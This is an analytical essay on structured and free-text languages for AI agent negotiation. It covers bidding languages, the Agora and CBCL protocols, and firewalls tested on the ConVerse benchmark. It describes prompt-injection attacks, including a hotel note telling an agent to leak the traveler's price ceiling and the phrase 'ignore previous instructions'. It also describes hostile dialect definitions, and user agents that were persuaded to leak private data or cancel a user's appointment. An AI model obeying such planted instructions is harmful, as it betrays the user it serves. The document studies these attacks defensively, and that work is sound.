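
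### Several terms, and conditions on them

Suppose the traveler wants free cancellation until 24 hours before arrival and would pay at most €150 a night for it, while the hotel wants at least €155, so no price works. If the deadline moves to 48 hours, the traveler has less freedom and would pay only €145, but the hotel has an extra day to resell the room and would accept €140. The agents can now agree, provided their messages have fields for both the price and the cancellation deadline.

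Conditions let the two sides agree before they know all the facts. For example, the traveler may be going to a trade fair that the organizers might still cancel. The agents could agree on €140 a night if the fair takes place and a €50 fee if it doesn't, which splits the cost of a cancellation. An offer without conditions would leave one side with the whole risk.

Besides checking the form of such an offer, somebody has to establish whether the fair took place. The agents would have to agree in advance how to decide that, as AP2 requires for its constraints.

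### Bundles

In a combinatorial auction, bidders can make offers for packages as well as single items. In *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*, Nisan compares languages for writing these offers and describes the basic trade-off as one between expressiveness and simplicity.

Packages matter because the value of one item often depends on what else the bidder gets. Nisan's examples are a left and a right sock, which are complements, and a red and a green T-shirt, which are partial substitutes. For the traveler, a flight to a city and a room there are complements, while two rooms for the same night are substitutes.

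A bidder who priced every package that *m* items can form would have to name 2^*m* − 1 prices, which is 1,023 for ten items and more than a billion for 30. Bidding languages therefore provide a shorthand. The basic unit is an atomic bid, which names one package and one price. With an OR bid, the bidder is willing to win any number of the listed packages that don't overlap and to pay the sum of their prices. With an XOR bid, the bidder will take at most one of the listed packages.

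Endriss (2009), in *Bidding Languages*, writes the two operators as formulas, in which v₁ and v₂ are bids and X is the set of items the bidder wins:

```
(v₁ XOR v₂)(X) = max{ v₁(X), v₂(X) }
(v₁ OR v₂)(X)  = max over all X₁ ⊆ X of [ v₁(X₁) + v₂(X \ X₁) ]
```

The XOR formula takes the better of the two bids. The OR formula takes the highest total possible from dividing the items between the two bids.

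Suppose the traveler's agent would pay €140 for a room facing the garden or €150 for one facing the sea. If it joins these bids with OR, it may pay €290 for both. Nisan shows that OR bids can represent all preferences without substitutes, and no others. XOR bids can represent any preferences, though the bids are sometimes very long.

For instance, a tour operator might want ten rooms, each worth €100 regardless of how many others it gets. An OR bid needs ten atomic bids, one per room. An XOR bid needs 1,023, one for each possible package, because only one of the listed packages can win. To offer €300 for three particular rooms, the operator has to list exactly that package at €300, since listing a smaller package at that price would offer too much for it.

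Combining OR and XOR helps with some preferences more than others. If each extra room is worth less to the operator than the one before, several XOR bids joined by OR can express this preference with 100 atomic bids. But suppose five of the rooms are in one hotel and five in another, and the operator wants its whole group in the same hotel. XOR bids joined by OR then need more than 60 atomic bids, while two OR bids joined by XOR, one for each hotel, need only ten.

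Nisan prefers OR bids with phantom items. A phantom item is a dummy with no value that only one bidder can bid on. If the operator adds the same phantom item to two bids, the bids overlap and can't both win. This language can reproduce any combination of OR and XOR without using more atomic bids. Nisan's results give these numbers for the ten rooms.

| What the operator wants | OR | XOR | OR with phantom items |
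|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of rooms, each worth the same | 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| One room, no matter which | Impossible | 10 | 10 |
| As many rooms as possible in a single hotel | Impossible | 62 | 10 |
| Any five rooms, with no value in fewer or in extra ones | Impossible | 252 | 252 |

The last row takes three words in English, and a form with a field for the quantity could express it in one line. A restricted language can therefore be very concise for the wishes its designers had in mind but very bad at expressing others that are just as simple.

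Some of these languages also allow bids that are easy to parse but hard to evaluate. An OR bid is a list of packages and prices, so software can easily check its form. But calculating how much the bid offers for a given set of items is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. An attacker who could send very long OR bids might therefore tie up an agent with valid messages, unless the language limited their length. XOR bids avoid this problem because the agent only has to find the highest-priced package that the set contains.

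Nisan also considers "applet bids", in which the bid is a computer program that calculates a price for any package of items. The programs must finish in a reasonable time, so the halting problem doesn't arise. They can express every reasonable set of preferences concisely, but Nisan sees no hope of an algorithm that allocates the items sensibly. An auctioneer can run a program on one package after another, but with 30 items there are a billion packages to try.

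### What richer offers are worth

Companies have used rich bidding languages for very large purchases. Sandholm founded CombineNet in 2000 to run auctions in which big companies choose their suppliers. In *Expressiveness in Mechanisms and its Relation to Efficiency*, he reports more than 500 such auctions, which covered over $40 billion of purchases and saved the buyers over $5 billion. The savings figure comes from the company's founder and depends on what the buyers would otherwise have paid.

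Package bids alone were much too limited for these auctions, even when bidders could mark some bids as mutually exclusive. Suppliers also used conditional discounts, discount schedules, constraints on the overall result, and bids that described an item's attributes. When Procter & Gamble bought displays for shops, some suppliers offered cardboard, printing or transport, while others offered finished displays. The software compared all the combinations and in effect redesigned the supply chain. It could do this only because the offers were in a form that an algorithm could process. Structured messages can therefore cover several terms, conditions and bundles, even in complicated deals.

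In *A Theory of Expressiveness in Mechanisms*, Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm (2008) studied the value of expressiveness more generally. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into an outcome, such as who gets which room at what price. One of their measures of its expressiveness counts the ways a single participant can affect the outcome. They proved an upper limit on a mechanism's expected efficiency that depends only on its expressiveness. The limit rises strictly as expressiveness increases, and in some cases a small increase raises it by an arbitrarily large amount. Sandholm explains that, according to the theory, a large class of auctions for multiple items can be arbitrarily inefficient without rich bids on combinations, unless the bidders have no private information.

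But raising an upper limit doesn't guarantee better deals. The theorem assumes that the participants reach the most efficient Nash equilibrium, where none of them could gain by changing strategy alone. Real agents may do worse. The theorem also doesn't account for the harm an attacker could do with the extra messages. Agents may also use the information they receive poorly. In *TERMS-Bench*, every model captured less surplus when the other side's language contained informative cues.

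A small addition can sometimes provide most of the benefit. The usual auction for search advertising doesn't let advertisers bid separately for each position on the page, which is inefficient when some prefer the top and others the middle. In simulations based on published industry knowledge, Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm found that allowing one extra bid, for the premium positions, removed almost all of this inefficiency in every setting they studied. If hotel bookings work the same way, a few well-chosen fields could recover much of what a bare price leaves out, but the advertising result doesn't show which fields those would be.

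### Giving reasons

Researchers in argumentation-based negotiation want agents to exchange reasons as well as offers. *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn et al., 2004) points out that models based on offers usually assume that each side knows its preferences in advance and keeps them. In practice, a buyer may lack the information to compare two deals, or may prefer a brand of car because of a false belief that it is safer. New information could change the buyer's mind, but an offer can't include it.

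Rahwan and colleagues describe several kinds of argument. A critique explains what is wrong with an offer. In one of their examples, a union rejects a new pension plan and the management designs another one, but the union had objected because the offer didn't reduce working hours. A justification supports an offer, as when an employee backs up a request for a raise with the year's achievements. Agents can also threaten each other or promise rewards.

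A critique can often fit in a fixed field. The traveler's agent could reject an offer and select "cancellation deadline" from a list of reasons. The hotel's agent could then change the deadline instead of an unrelated term such as breakfast. Justifications are harder to list in advance and to verify.

Arguments are hard to separate from manipulation. Rahwan and colleagues define an argument as information that may let an agent justify its own position or influence the other side's. A hotel's false claim that it has only one room left meets that definition. A language that lets hotels explain their prices will usually also let them give false explanations.

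For years the claim that reasons improve deals had little experimental support. *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands et al., 2010) tested it by letting simulated agents ask about each other's goals. In the paper's introductory example, a customer wants to rent a car for four days but can't agree on a price with the agency. The agency asks what the car is for, learns that the customer is going to a conference in Sydney, and instead sells them a plane ticket for $250, a deal they couldn't have reached by only exchanging prices for the car.

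The researchers ran 168,200 simulated negotiations for each of three scenarios. In half of them, agents could only make offers, and in the other half they could also ask about goals and suggest cheaper ways to achieve them. The agents' estimates of the value of each other's goods ranged from 70% too low to 70% too high.

With one buyer and one seller, asking about goals never made the result worse for either. It made no difference when the buyer overvalued the seller's goods, because the two agreed on a deal immediately. When the buyer undervalued the goods, offers alone produced no deals, but asking about goals led to some. When both agents had goals and could ask about them, they reached more and better deals but exchanged more messages.

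The results were less favorable when both agents had goals but only one could ask questions and give advice. The adviser sometimes did worse than with offers alone, because the other agent learned about new options while the adviser ran out of its own. Pasquier and colleagues attribute this partly to how they programmed the agents to bargain.

These agents suggested only alternatives they believed to be cheaper. A real hotel might recommend whatever earned it the most, or raise its price after learning that the traveler had to attend a conference next door. Pasquier and colleagues note that revealing preferences can weaken a negotiator's position. Their agents also didn't need English, because the simulation generated their goals and plans as tree structures. Programs that share a vocabulary of goals can therefore exchange at least some reasons without a free-text field.

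### Terms nobody foresaw

An argument can also add something new to the deal. Rahwan and colleagues describe a manager who can't offer a raise but proposes shorter working hours instead. The hotel's late checkout in exchange for skipping breakfast is the same kind of trade, and a schema can't express it unless someone foresaw it.

An agent can propose a late checkout in free text immediately, but that may not complete the deal, because the hotel's booking software may have nowhere to record it. Somebody still has to turn the sentence into a term that both sides' systems can carry out, or leave it to the front desk staff.

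### Counting the messages

A crude way to compare languages is to count the messages they allow. If we leave the arrival date out of the hotel's offer and cap the price at €999.99, the price can be anything from 1 to 99,999 cents. With 1 to 30 nights and three cancellation terms, there are 99,999 × 30 × 3 = 8,999,910 possible offers. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so an offer carries about 23 bits. A note of 200 printable characters can carry about 1,300 bits.

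The count gives some idea of how thoroughly a developer can test an agent. A program that tried 1,000 offers a second would get through all 9 million in two and a half hours, but nobody could try all the notes. Even the test of every offer would cover only single messages. A sequence of ten offers carries about 231 bits, so there are far too many possible sequences to test them all.

However, the bit count is a poor measure of danger. The traveler's secret ceiling is one of 99,999 prices, so an agent can reveal it in fewer than 17 bits by opening with an offer of €150. An instruction to accept at once might take a dozen characters, or about 80 bits. A digital signature of 2,048 bits is larger than the whole note, but correct code only checks whether it is valid. The danger depends on what the receiving program can do in response to a message, and on whether that response serves the traveler.

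### Using English to agree on something narrower

Two agents can use different formats for different messages. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) presented Agora in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. In this protocol, agents use natural language for rare requests and structured messages for common ones. The researchers wanted communication to be versatile, efficient to run and easy for developers to support, and argued that no single format does well on all three.

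In the first demonstration, an agent for a London tour company asks a weather agent for forecasts. At first both write in English, and each exchange costs an average of $0.020 in model use. They then use English to negotiate a narrower format. The tour agent will send a place and a date, and the weather agent will reply with a temperature, an amount of rain, and one of the words "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". Each agent's model writes a short program to handle its side, and from then on the programs exchange forecasts without using the models. Setting this up cost $0.043, so it paid for itself by the third use.

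The agents record the agreement in a protocol document, a plain-text description that contains everything another agent needs to follow the same format. Each later message contains the request, a fingerprint computed from the document's text to identify it, and a list of places to download the document. An agent that has never seen the format can download the document, check that the fingerprint matches, and have its model either handle the message or write a program to do so.

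The second demonstration had 100 agents: 85 assistants and 15 that offered services such as hotel bookings, taxis and food delivery. Model use across 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone. As the agents shared more protocol documents, they used the models less often.

Marro and colleagues were trying to reduce costs, and neither demonstration included an agent that tried to cheat another. Still, the agreed format has some of the advantages that LangSec researchers look for. The weather agent can now send only two numbers and one of four words, all of which ordinary code can check, but it can't report conditions those words don't cover, such as fog.

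Free text can still reach a model in Agora in two ways. First, a protocol document is text from another party, and the receiving model may turn it into working code. The receiver can use the fingerprint to check that the document is the one the sender meant, but not that it is safe to follow. Second, agents can return to natural language when a program fails, so a hostile partner that causes a failure may be able to send text directly to the model. An agent could refuse to switch back, but it would then lose the flexibility that Agora is supposed to provide.

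*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a comparison of agent protocols, credits Agora with making repeated exchanges cheaper while keeping the flexibility to handle new tasks. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) describes a similar layer, in which agents propose formats in natural language, then save and share the ones they agree on. The white paper leaves open how to reward agents for sharing formats and how to get them to settle on common ones. Settling on a common format could be especially difficult in a negotiation, because the two sides may benefit from different formats. For example, a hotel that would rather not offer free cancellation could propose a format with no field for it.

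## Can an agent language grow and still be parsed safely?

Agora lets two agents narrow what they write to each other, but they do so in English, and a language model may turn the result into code. An agent language called CBCL instead lets agents add new kinds of message by exchanging templates that ordinary software can check before use. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) describes the language as the first agent protocol designed from the start on LangSec principles. O'Connor took the name from McCarthy's Common Business Communication Language, which McCarthy wanted to be able to grow as programs improved. O'Connor tries to allow this growth while keeping the input language a DCFL.

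### Eight message types and a way to add more

A CBCL message is a list in parentheses that starts with its type, much as McCarthy's messages did. CBCL has eight core message types, called performatives. Agents exchange information with `tell`, `ask` and `reply`, and open and close a session with `hello` and `bye`. They acknowledge with `ok`, report a failure with `error` and call off an earlier request with `cancel`.

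None of the eight performatives is an offer or an acceptance, so to bargain, agents have to put their offers inside a general type such as `tell` or add a dialect, which is a named collection of extra performatives. A draft from June 2025, also called *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2025), suggests a dialect for awarding contracts, with performatives for requesting proposals, submitting a bid and choosing a winner.

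An agent sends a new dialect as an ordinary CBCL message. The message begins with `meta`, followed by `define` to specify a new dialect or `teach` to pass an existing one to another agent. The `query` operation checks whether an agent knows a dialect. Because definitions use the same notation as other messages, an agent doesn't need a second parser, which attackers could also target.

O'Connor's main example is a dialect called `logistics`. It adds one performative, `track-shipment`, which takes a package number and, optionally, a route and a priority. The definition includes a template for turning the new performative into a core one. It also declares that expanded messages will have at most 16 levels of nesting and 4,096 characters, and that checking the dialect will take at most one second. Once an agent has installed the dialect, it can process this message:

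```
(lang logistics
  (track-shipment "PKG-123" :route "A->B"))
```

The first line identifies the dialect. The agent's software looks up the template, inserts the package number and the route, and sets the priority to "normal" because the sender gave none. Apart from a label for the subject area, the result is:

```
(tell @tracking-svc
  (shipment-request :package "PKG-123"
    :route "A->B" :priority "normal"))
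```

The new performative is shorthand for a `tell` that any agent could already have sent. This makes dialects easy to check, but the tracking service still needs software to handle a `shipment-request`. CBCL can't specify what the request means. A dialect's author can include example messages with their expected expansions, and O'Connor recommends that agents run these before claiming to support the dialect. Running them can expose a template that works differently on two machines, but not a difference in interpretation, such as one company taking "urgent" to mean today and another taking it to mean tomorrow.

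### Three rules for new dialects

An agent checks a dialect against three rules before installing it, and keeps enforcing the second rule's limits while processing messages. O'Connor tested each rule with hostile input.

| Rule | Hostile input | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No recursion: a template may not refer to itself, directly or through other templates | `bomb`, whose template contains `bomb` twice; `ping` and `pong`, which expand into each other | The agent rejected the dialect |
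| Declared limits: at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters after expansion and one second of checking | A message with too many levels; a template with too much output | Processing stopped with an error |
| No redefinition of the eight core performatives | A new version of `tell` that deletes a database table | The agent rejected the dialect |

The first rule seems to be mainly a second safeguard. Templates can insert values, choose among fixed alternatives and put several expressions in a row, but the software expands each message once and does not expand the result. A template that referred to itself should therefore expand only one step, even if the agent accepted it.

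### Why the language stays deterministic

Adding a dialect could easily take a language out of the DCFL class, because the union of two DCFLs isn't always a DCFL. Suppose one dialect lists any number of rooms and then one guest per room, while another lists the rooms and then two guests per room. A parser for the first can add a marker to its stack for each room and remove one for each guest. A parser for the second can add markers the same way but remove one after every second guest. But if a message might be in either dialect, the list of rooms doesn't indicate which method to use, and no deterministic pushdown automaton can recognize the combined language.

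CBCL avoids the problem by requiring every dialect message to start with `lang` and the dialect's name. No two dialects on the same agent may share a name, so the parser knows which rules apply before it reads the rest of the message. O'Connor's proof starts from the core language, which is a deterministic context-free language (DCFL), and shows that adding one labeled dialect always produces another DCFL. The language therefore remains a DCFL after any finite number of dialects are added.

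O'Connor had earlier described the language in *CBCL* (November 2025), an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal in the format used by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardizes Internet protocols. That version of the argument relied partly on the false claim that replacing parts of a DCFL with other DCFLs always gives a DCFL. The two rooming dialects are a counterexample. A language whose only messages are "x" and "y" is a DCFL, but replacing "x" with the first dialect and "y" with the second gives the combination that no deterministic parser can handle. The 2026 proof uses the labels instead.

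### What the proofs and tests cover

O'Connor wrote the proofs in Lean 4, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. The proofs cover 176 theorems, with no unproved steps or added assumptions. Of these, 50 concern the result about dialects, and 51 concern turning messages into text and back without changing them.

Four results matter most for security. First, the parser always finishes. O'Connor proved this by giving it a budget of four steps per character plus one and showing that the budget is always enough. Second, the parser accepts exactly the messages in the formal grammar. Third, parsing a message, validating it and checking any dialect it defines always ends in a result or an error. Fourth, installing a dialect keeps the language a DCFL if the dialect has a new name and leaves the core performatives unchanged.

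Lean can also turn such a formal description into a working program, and O'Connor extracted a parser this way. But the version intended for everyday use is a separate Rust library of about 11,000 lines with a handwritten parser, so the theorems don't apply directly to it. O'Connor tested the library with automatically generated messages, wrote five programs to fuzz different parts of it, and compared its decisions with those of the extracted parser. These checks cover only the messages tried, so the Rust library has weaker assurance than the Lean parser.

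The checks add very little delay. On an Apple M4 processor, the Rust library took 386 nanoseconds to parse and check a simple `tell`, and about a microsecond for a message defining a dialect. O'Connor also simulated agents passing a dialect to each other. In a network of 100 agents that could all reach one another, every agent had it after about three rounds. Each agent checks the rules for itself before installing anything, but O'Connor acknowledges that the protocol doesn't stop redundant or badly designed dialects from spreading.

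Five example dialects, with 37 performatives between them, satisfied the three rules. They cover farming, planning, moving assets between blockchains, managing artifacts, and email. None is for negotiation. The attacks in the tests all targeted the parser or the template software, and O'Connor didn't test whether CBCL makes an agent built on a language model harder to manipulate.

### What a template can't calculate

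O'Connor names four things that dialect templates can't do. All four could come up in a negotiation over a hotel room.

| Limit | O'Connor's example | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming lists nested to any depth | Flattening a nested list | Turning packages within packages into one list of extras |
| Making one field depend on another | A checksum over the other fields | Requiring the payment date to come before the arrival date |
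| Calculating over a list of any length | Summing the items in an invoice | Checking the total price |
| Checking a message against an earlier one | Matching a reply to its thread | Checking that an acceptance repeats the offered price |

Suppose the hotel charges €420 for three nights, €45 for breakfast and €30 for parking, but gives the total as €525. The items add up to €495, but CBCL accepts the message because the total is a number in the right place. The traveler's agent needs ordinary code to find the extra €30. If the invoice leaves out whether its prices include tax, the two companies' code may calculate different totals, even though their parsers parse every field identically.

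O'Connor presents these limits as necessary for staying within DCFLs and as a deliberate way to bound the attack surface, but the language class accounts for only some of them. For example, a machine with a stack can easily flatten a nested list by copying everything except the inner brackets. CBCL's templates can't because they allow no recursion, which is a tighter restriction than the language class requires.

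Moving the arithmetic into application code is reasonable, since a payment program has to do arithmetic anyway, but the proofs then don't cover it. Many of the flaws Louck found in commerce platforms were in this kind of code, which acts on a message after the parser has accepted it.

### Free text gets through

The content of a core message can be any quoted string. One of O'Connor's first examples is `(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")`. The hotel could put its whole note in such a message, including an instruction to reveal the traveler's ceiling. The parser would correctly accept it, and the agent might then pass it to a language model.

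A hotel dialect could avoid free text in its own performatives. The Internet-Draft lets a template test whether a value is a number or belongs to a fixed list, so a dialect could recognize only three cancellation terms. But it couldn't remove the free text from `tell`, because the third rule prohibits any change to the core performatives, so the traveler's agent would need a separate policy of refusing quoted text from hotels. Even the shipment example allows free text, since its template would accept a paragraph of English as the route.

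O'Connor is more optimistic, arguing in the 2026 paper that CBCL addresses the parser-level weakness behind prompt injection because its parser never confuses instructions with data. This is true of the parser, but prompt injection happens later, in the model. O'Connor also cites ClawWorm, an experimental worm that succeeded in 64.5% of attempts against a framework whose models couldn't tell their owners' instructions from other text. O'Connor argues that CBCL solves the underlying problem by making a message's origin explicit. The software could use the origin to limit what the model may do. Just showing the origin to the model would be another way of marking text as untrusted, which David C expects to make attacks harder without preventing them.

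O'Connor also judges CBCL more generously than other protocols. He places MCP in the highest class of the Chomsky hierarchy because the tools an agent calls may run arbitrary code. He places KQML and FIPA-ACL above DCFLs because they don't restrict the content inside their messages, although their outer structure is deterministic. But CBCL doesn't restrict the content of a quoted string either, and a CBCL agent can call tools. The claim that CBCL has no weird machines covers only the parser and the software that expands templates, according to a footnote. An agent that gave CBCL strings to a language model would also belong in the highest class by the standard O'Connor applies to MCP.

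### Dialects that follow the rules and still do harm

The three rules don't restrict where a template sends a message. A hostile dialect could define a "counteroffer" that expands into a `tell` addressed to a rival hotel and still pass every check. A signature could show who wrote the dialect, but the paper makes signatures optional and leaves key distribution to others. The stricter Internet-Draft requires each dialect to name its author and advises agents to reject unsigned dialects from strangers.

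Dialect names are another weak point, because the traveler's agent and the hotel's agent may have learned different dialects called `hotel`. An agent refuses a second dialect with the same name as one it already has, unless the two are identical, but this rule covers only its own dialects. In O'Connor's examples, a message gives only the dialect's name, so both agents could accept the same offer and expand it differently. Agora avoids this by including a fingerprint of the format's description in its messages. CBCL also computes a fingerprint for each dialect, but uses it at installation.

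The proofs guarantee identical parsing only among programs that follow the same grammar. O'Connor refers readers to the Internet-Draft for the full grammar, but the rules published there have errors. Every DCFL has an unambiguous grammar, but these rules allow `42` to be read as either an identifier or a number. They also allow only core message types inside a `lang` message, so a program that followed them exactly would reject `track-shipment`. Developers could copy the Lean version's formal grammar instead, but those working from the draft would have to guess what O'Connor meant, and they could guess differently.

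### A smaller class that still allows nesting

O'Connor chose DCFLs as the smallest class that allows nesting and lets people check whether two parsers are equivalent, but *Visibly Pushdown Languages* (Alur and Madhusudan, 2005) describes a smaller class that does both. In these languages, each symbol always has the same effect on the parser's stack. An opening bracket adds an item, a closing bracket removes one, and other symbols leave the stack unchanged.

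The hotel's nested offer, `if(breakfast, 150, if(parking, 145, 140))`, fits this pattern, but its list of concessions, `BP/PB`, does not, because "B" adds an item before the slash and removes one after it. Lists of this form still make up a DCFL. *Seventy Years of Parsing*, a 2026 survey by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, confirms that visibly pushdown languages are a strict subset of the DCFLs.

The smaller class, visibly pushdown languages, is especially useful for a language that grows. Alur and Madhusudan proved that a general procedure can decide whether one visibly pushdown language contains another, which is impossible for DCFLs. A hotel chain could use this procedure to check that an update won't reject old offers, and a traveler's agent could use it to check that a proposed dialect allows nothing outside its owner's policy.

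The procedure works because two of these parsers always add and remove stack items at the same moments. Their stacks stay the same height, so one machine can run both parsers by storing pairs of items on a single stack. With ordinary pushdown automata, one parser might need to add an item just as the other removes one, and a single stack can't handle both operations. To compare two versions, a program builds a machine that accepts only messages valid in the old version and invalid in the new one, then checks whether it accepts any.

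This check requires both versions to agree on which symbols open and close a level. It can take exponential time for nondeterministic parsers. *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata* (Okhotin and Salomaa, 2014), which uses an older name for the same machines, reports that it takes only polynomial time for deterministic ones. Jia, Kumar and Tan (2021) built a parser generator for this class of languages, and the parsers it produces run in time proportional to the length of the message.

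CBCL's structure appears to fit the smaller class already, since parentheses do all the nesting. The software would first have to turn each quoted string into a single unit, so that a parenthesis inside a hotel's note wouldn't count as nesting. O'Connor plans to use visibly pushdown languages for rules about the shape of expanded messages because containment is decidable for them. This would also fit the LangSec (2026) workshop organizers' advice to make a recognizer only as powerful as its message format requires.

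A regular language can express nested messages if the depth of nesting is limited. Lucas and colleagues show this by giving a finite automaton one state for every possible sequence of open brackets. The Internet-Draft requires parsers to limit nesting and recommends a maximum of 32 levels, so O'Connor's objection that regular languages can't express nested messages doesn't apply to it. A stack is still much more convenient in practice. With two kinds of bracket and 32 levels, the automaton needs about 8.6 billion states, while a stack needs room for 32 items.

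Before signing a dialect, however, a CBCL agent converts it to a standard form that puts a length in front of each string. As with other length fields, this takes the form outside the DCFLs unless the length has a maximum. An agent can produce the form from a message it has already parsed, so no agent has to parse the form itself unless someone sends it.

### Few signs of use outside the project

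CBCL does not seem to have attracted independent tests or outside users. Its Internet-Draft expired on May 11, 2026, and no newer version seems to have replaced it. Internet-Drafts are works in progress and don't imply the IETF's support. The IETF approved a request for a session on agent communication in June 2026, according to the document history of *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), but the IETF's page for the proposed working group still listed no charter in July.

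O'Connor has published the code, along with an experimental way to send CBCL messages and small payments over a decentralized network. Unsigned online notes about the paper, also titled *CBCL*, describe later additions to the Rust library, including signature checks, rules for message order, and a dialect for sealed-bid auctions. The auction dialect would be the project's first example close to negotiation.

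Other projects compromise differently between growth and checking. One Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF defines a protocol with only four message types, a fixed 64-bit header and a bound on the processing time for each message. Developers can extend it with fields that each include their type and length. DelftClaw, presented in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Emilov, 2026), allows much more growth. Its agents, built on language models, turn a shared written description of a protocol into code. Such a description could include a rule for adding up an invoice, which CBCL's templates can't express, but the traveler would then depend on a model to write the code for the sum correctly.

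## How much protection do fixed fields give in tests?

O'Connor never tested whether CBCL makes an agent harder to manipulate, but other researchers have tested a different restricted language for this. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between a user's agent and a service provider's agent and turns the provider's free text into fixed fields. In simulated travel planning, this cut the success rate of security attacks on GPT-5 from 55.3% to 1.1%. However, the researchers didn't measure how well the agents haggled or try to defend against lies told in valid fields, both of which matter a great deal in a negotiation.

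### Turning a message into fields

The researchers define a language for each kind of task as ℒ = (K, V, T). K is a finite set of permitted keys, or field names. V gives each key either a list of valid values or a type, and T sets the type for keys whose values can't be listed. For example, a room type must come from a list, a price must be a number, and a stay must consist of two dates. Free text is allowed only for names, such as those of hotels and airlines. There is no key for a general message, so there would be no field for the hotel's note.

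An LLM drafts this language from transcripts of harmless conversations. The researchers left out transcripts of attacks because the LLM might have used them to add fields that only an attacker needs, such as a full medical history.

In their worked example, a travel company's agent recommends two hotels in Berlin. Its message also asks who the traveler works for, supposedly to find a corporate discount, and what the traveler's budget is. The software handles the message in three stages:

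1. A language model, the converter, reads the message and writes down candidate fields, including some that the language doesn't permit.
2. An ordinary program checks every field and drops any with an unknown key or an invalid value.
3. The program replaces each name with a label, such as `hotel_1`, and restores the name when the traveler's agent replies.

| In the message | Candidate field | Result |
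|---|---|---|
| March 15 to 18 | `requested_dates` | Kept |
| Marriott Potsdamer Platz | `property_name` | Replaced with `hotel_1` |
| €145 a night | `price_per_night` | Kept |
| Request for the employer's name | `employer_name_needed` | Dropped |
| Promise of 15–20% savings | `persuasion_context` | Dropped |
| Question about the budget | `budget_confirmation_needed` | Kept |

The labels matter because a hostile company could call its hotel "ignore previous instructions". The conversion also loses harmless information, such as the message's praise for the Marriott's spa.

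Abdelnabi and colleagues' argument that the converter doesn't have to be reliable, because the checking program catches its errors, holds only for text that has no place in the language. If a hostile message led the converter to record €45 instead of €145, the program would accept it, because the wrong value has the right type. This would be a parser differential, with a language model as one of the parsers.

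### Making the user's own data less precise

Agents also reveal too much even when no one manipulates them, so the researchers added a second firewall between the user's files and the user's agent. Whenever the agent looks something up, another language model rewrites the result before the agent receives it. A home address becomes "Paris area", an age becomes "adult", and a medical appointment becomes a date on which the traveler isn't available. The model blocks passport numbers. It receives only the data and a set of rules, not the other side's messages, so a hostile hotel can't manipulate it into revealing more.

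A language model wrote these rules too, by comparing harmless conversations with attacks. The firewall applies them to one detail at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that a combination of vague details could still identify someone. A rare allergy, a small region and a few unavailable dates might be enough.

For a negotiation, the bigger problem is that the travel rules let the agent share its user's budget. A travel planner needs the budget to suggest suitable trips, but a hotel could use it to set its price. The agent also still replies in ordinary English, and one of the paper's examples shows the risk. A seller's agent pushes a house at $485,000 to a buyer with a limit of $450,000. With the firewalls on, the buyer's agent declines and asks for something in the "$400-450K" range. The researchers count this as a successful defense because the agent kept to its budget, but in a real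 negotiation that reply would tell the seller the most the buyer could pay.

### The attacks in ConVerse

The researchers used the benchmark from *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), which has 12 fictional users who want help with travel, real estate or insurance. Each user's agent can search emails, medical records and bank details, and can send emails or change the calendar on the user's behalf. The provider's agent has a catalog of 158 to 184 options in each domain. It helps with the task while pursuing an attack.

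Of the 864 attacks, 611 are attempts to extract private information. The other 253 are security attacks, which are attempts to make the agent do something the user wouldn't want. About 61% of the security attacks are attempts at upselling, and the rest are attempts to get the agent to cancel things the user already has or send harmful emails. In one case, a user wanted to close on a house without affecting any work commitments. The provider's agent claimed that buyers had to keep certain days free, and the user's agent canceled a performance review about a promotion.

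The attacks in ConVerse are closer to persuasion than to prompt injection, because the provider gives a plausible reason for a request that belongs to the task. Restricting the language agents can use should help less against persuasion than against prompt injection, so ConVerse is a fairly demanding test of fixed fields.

Gomaa and colleagues tested seven models without protection. On travel planning, privacy attacks succeeded in 28% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89% against GPT-5. Security attacks succeeded in 2% of cases against Claude Haiku 3.5 and 55% against GPT-5. But Haiku completed only 64% of the required parts of its plans in the security tests, compared with 95% for GPT-5, so some of its resistance may be due to doing less of the task.

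### What the firewalls stopped

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested each firewall separately with GPT-5 on travel planning. The table gives attack success rates, each followed by its 95% margin of error.

| Protection | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% ± 3.5 | 55.3% ± 9.9 |
| Less precise user data only | 29.3% ± 6.1 | 30.8% ± 9.3 |
| Fixed fields only | 20.7% ± 5.5 | 1.1% ± 2.9 |
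| Both | 7.8% ± 3.7 | 3.3% ± 4.0 |

Fixed fields provided nearly all the protection against security attacks. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with both firewalls (3.3%) than with fixed fields alone (1.1%), but this is probably chance, since the difference is three successes versus one in about 92 attempts. Against privacy attacks, each firewall helped a lot and using both worked best. Fixed fields remove the pretext for a request, and the other firewall limits what the agent can reveal in response.

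Three other models showed the same pattern on travel planning. Coverage, measured here during the privacy attacks, is the share of the plan's required parts that the agent completed.

| Model | Privacy attacks | Security attacks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% → 7.8% | 55.3% → 3.3% | 96.6% → 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% → 9.2% | 32.6% → 2.3% | 90.5% → 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% → 7.3% | 4.4% → 1.1% | 95.2% → 98.2% |
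| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% → 8.1% | 19.0% → 1.2% | 83.1% → 96.2% |

The firewalls mostly didn't make the plans worse. With them, GPT-5's average plan rating rose from 8.1 to 8.4 out of 10 during privacy attacks and from 7.7 to 8.3 during security attacks. The researchers suggest this is because the agents had less irrelevant text to deal with. But these conversations all contained an attack, so part of the gain may come from stopping it, and an agent dealing with an honest hotel might not benefit.

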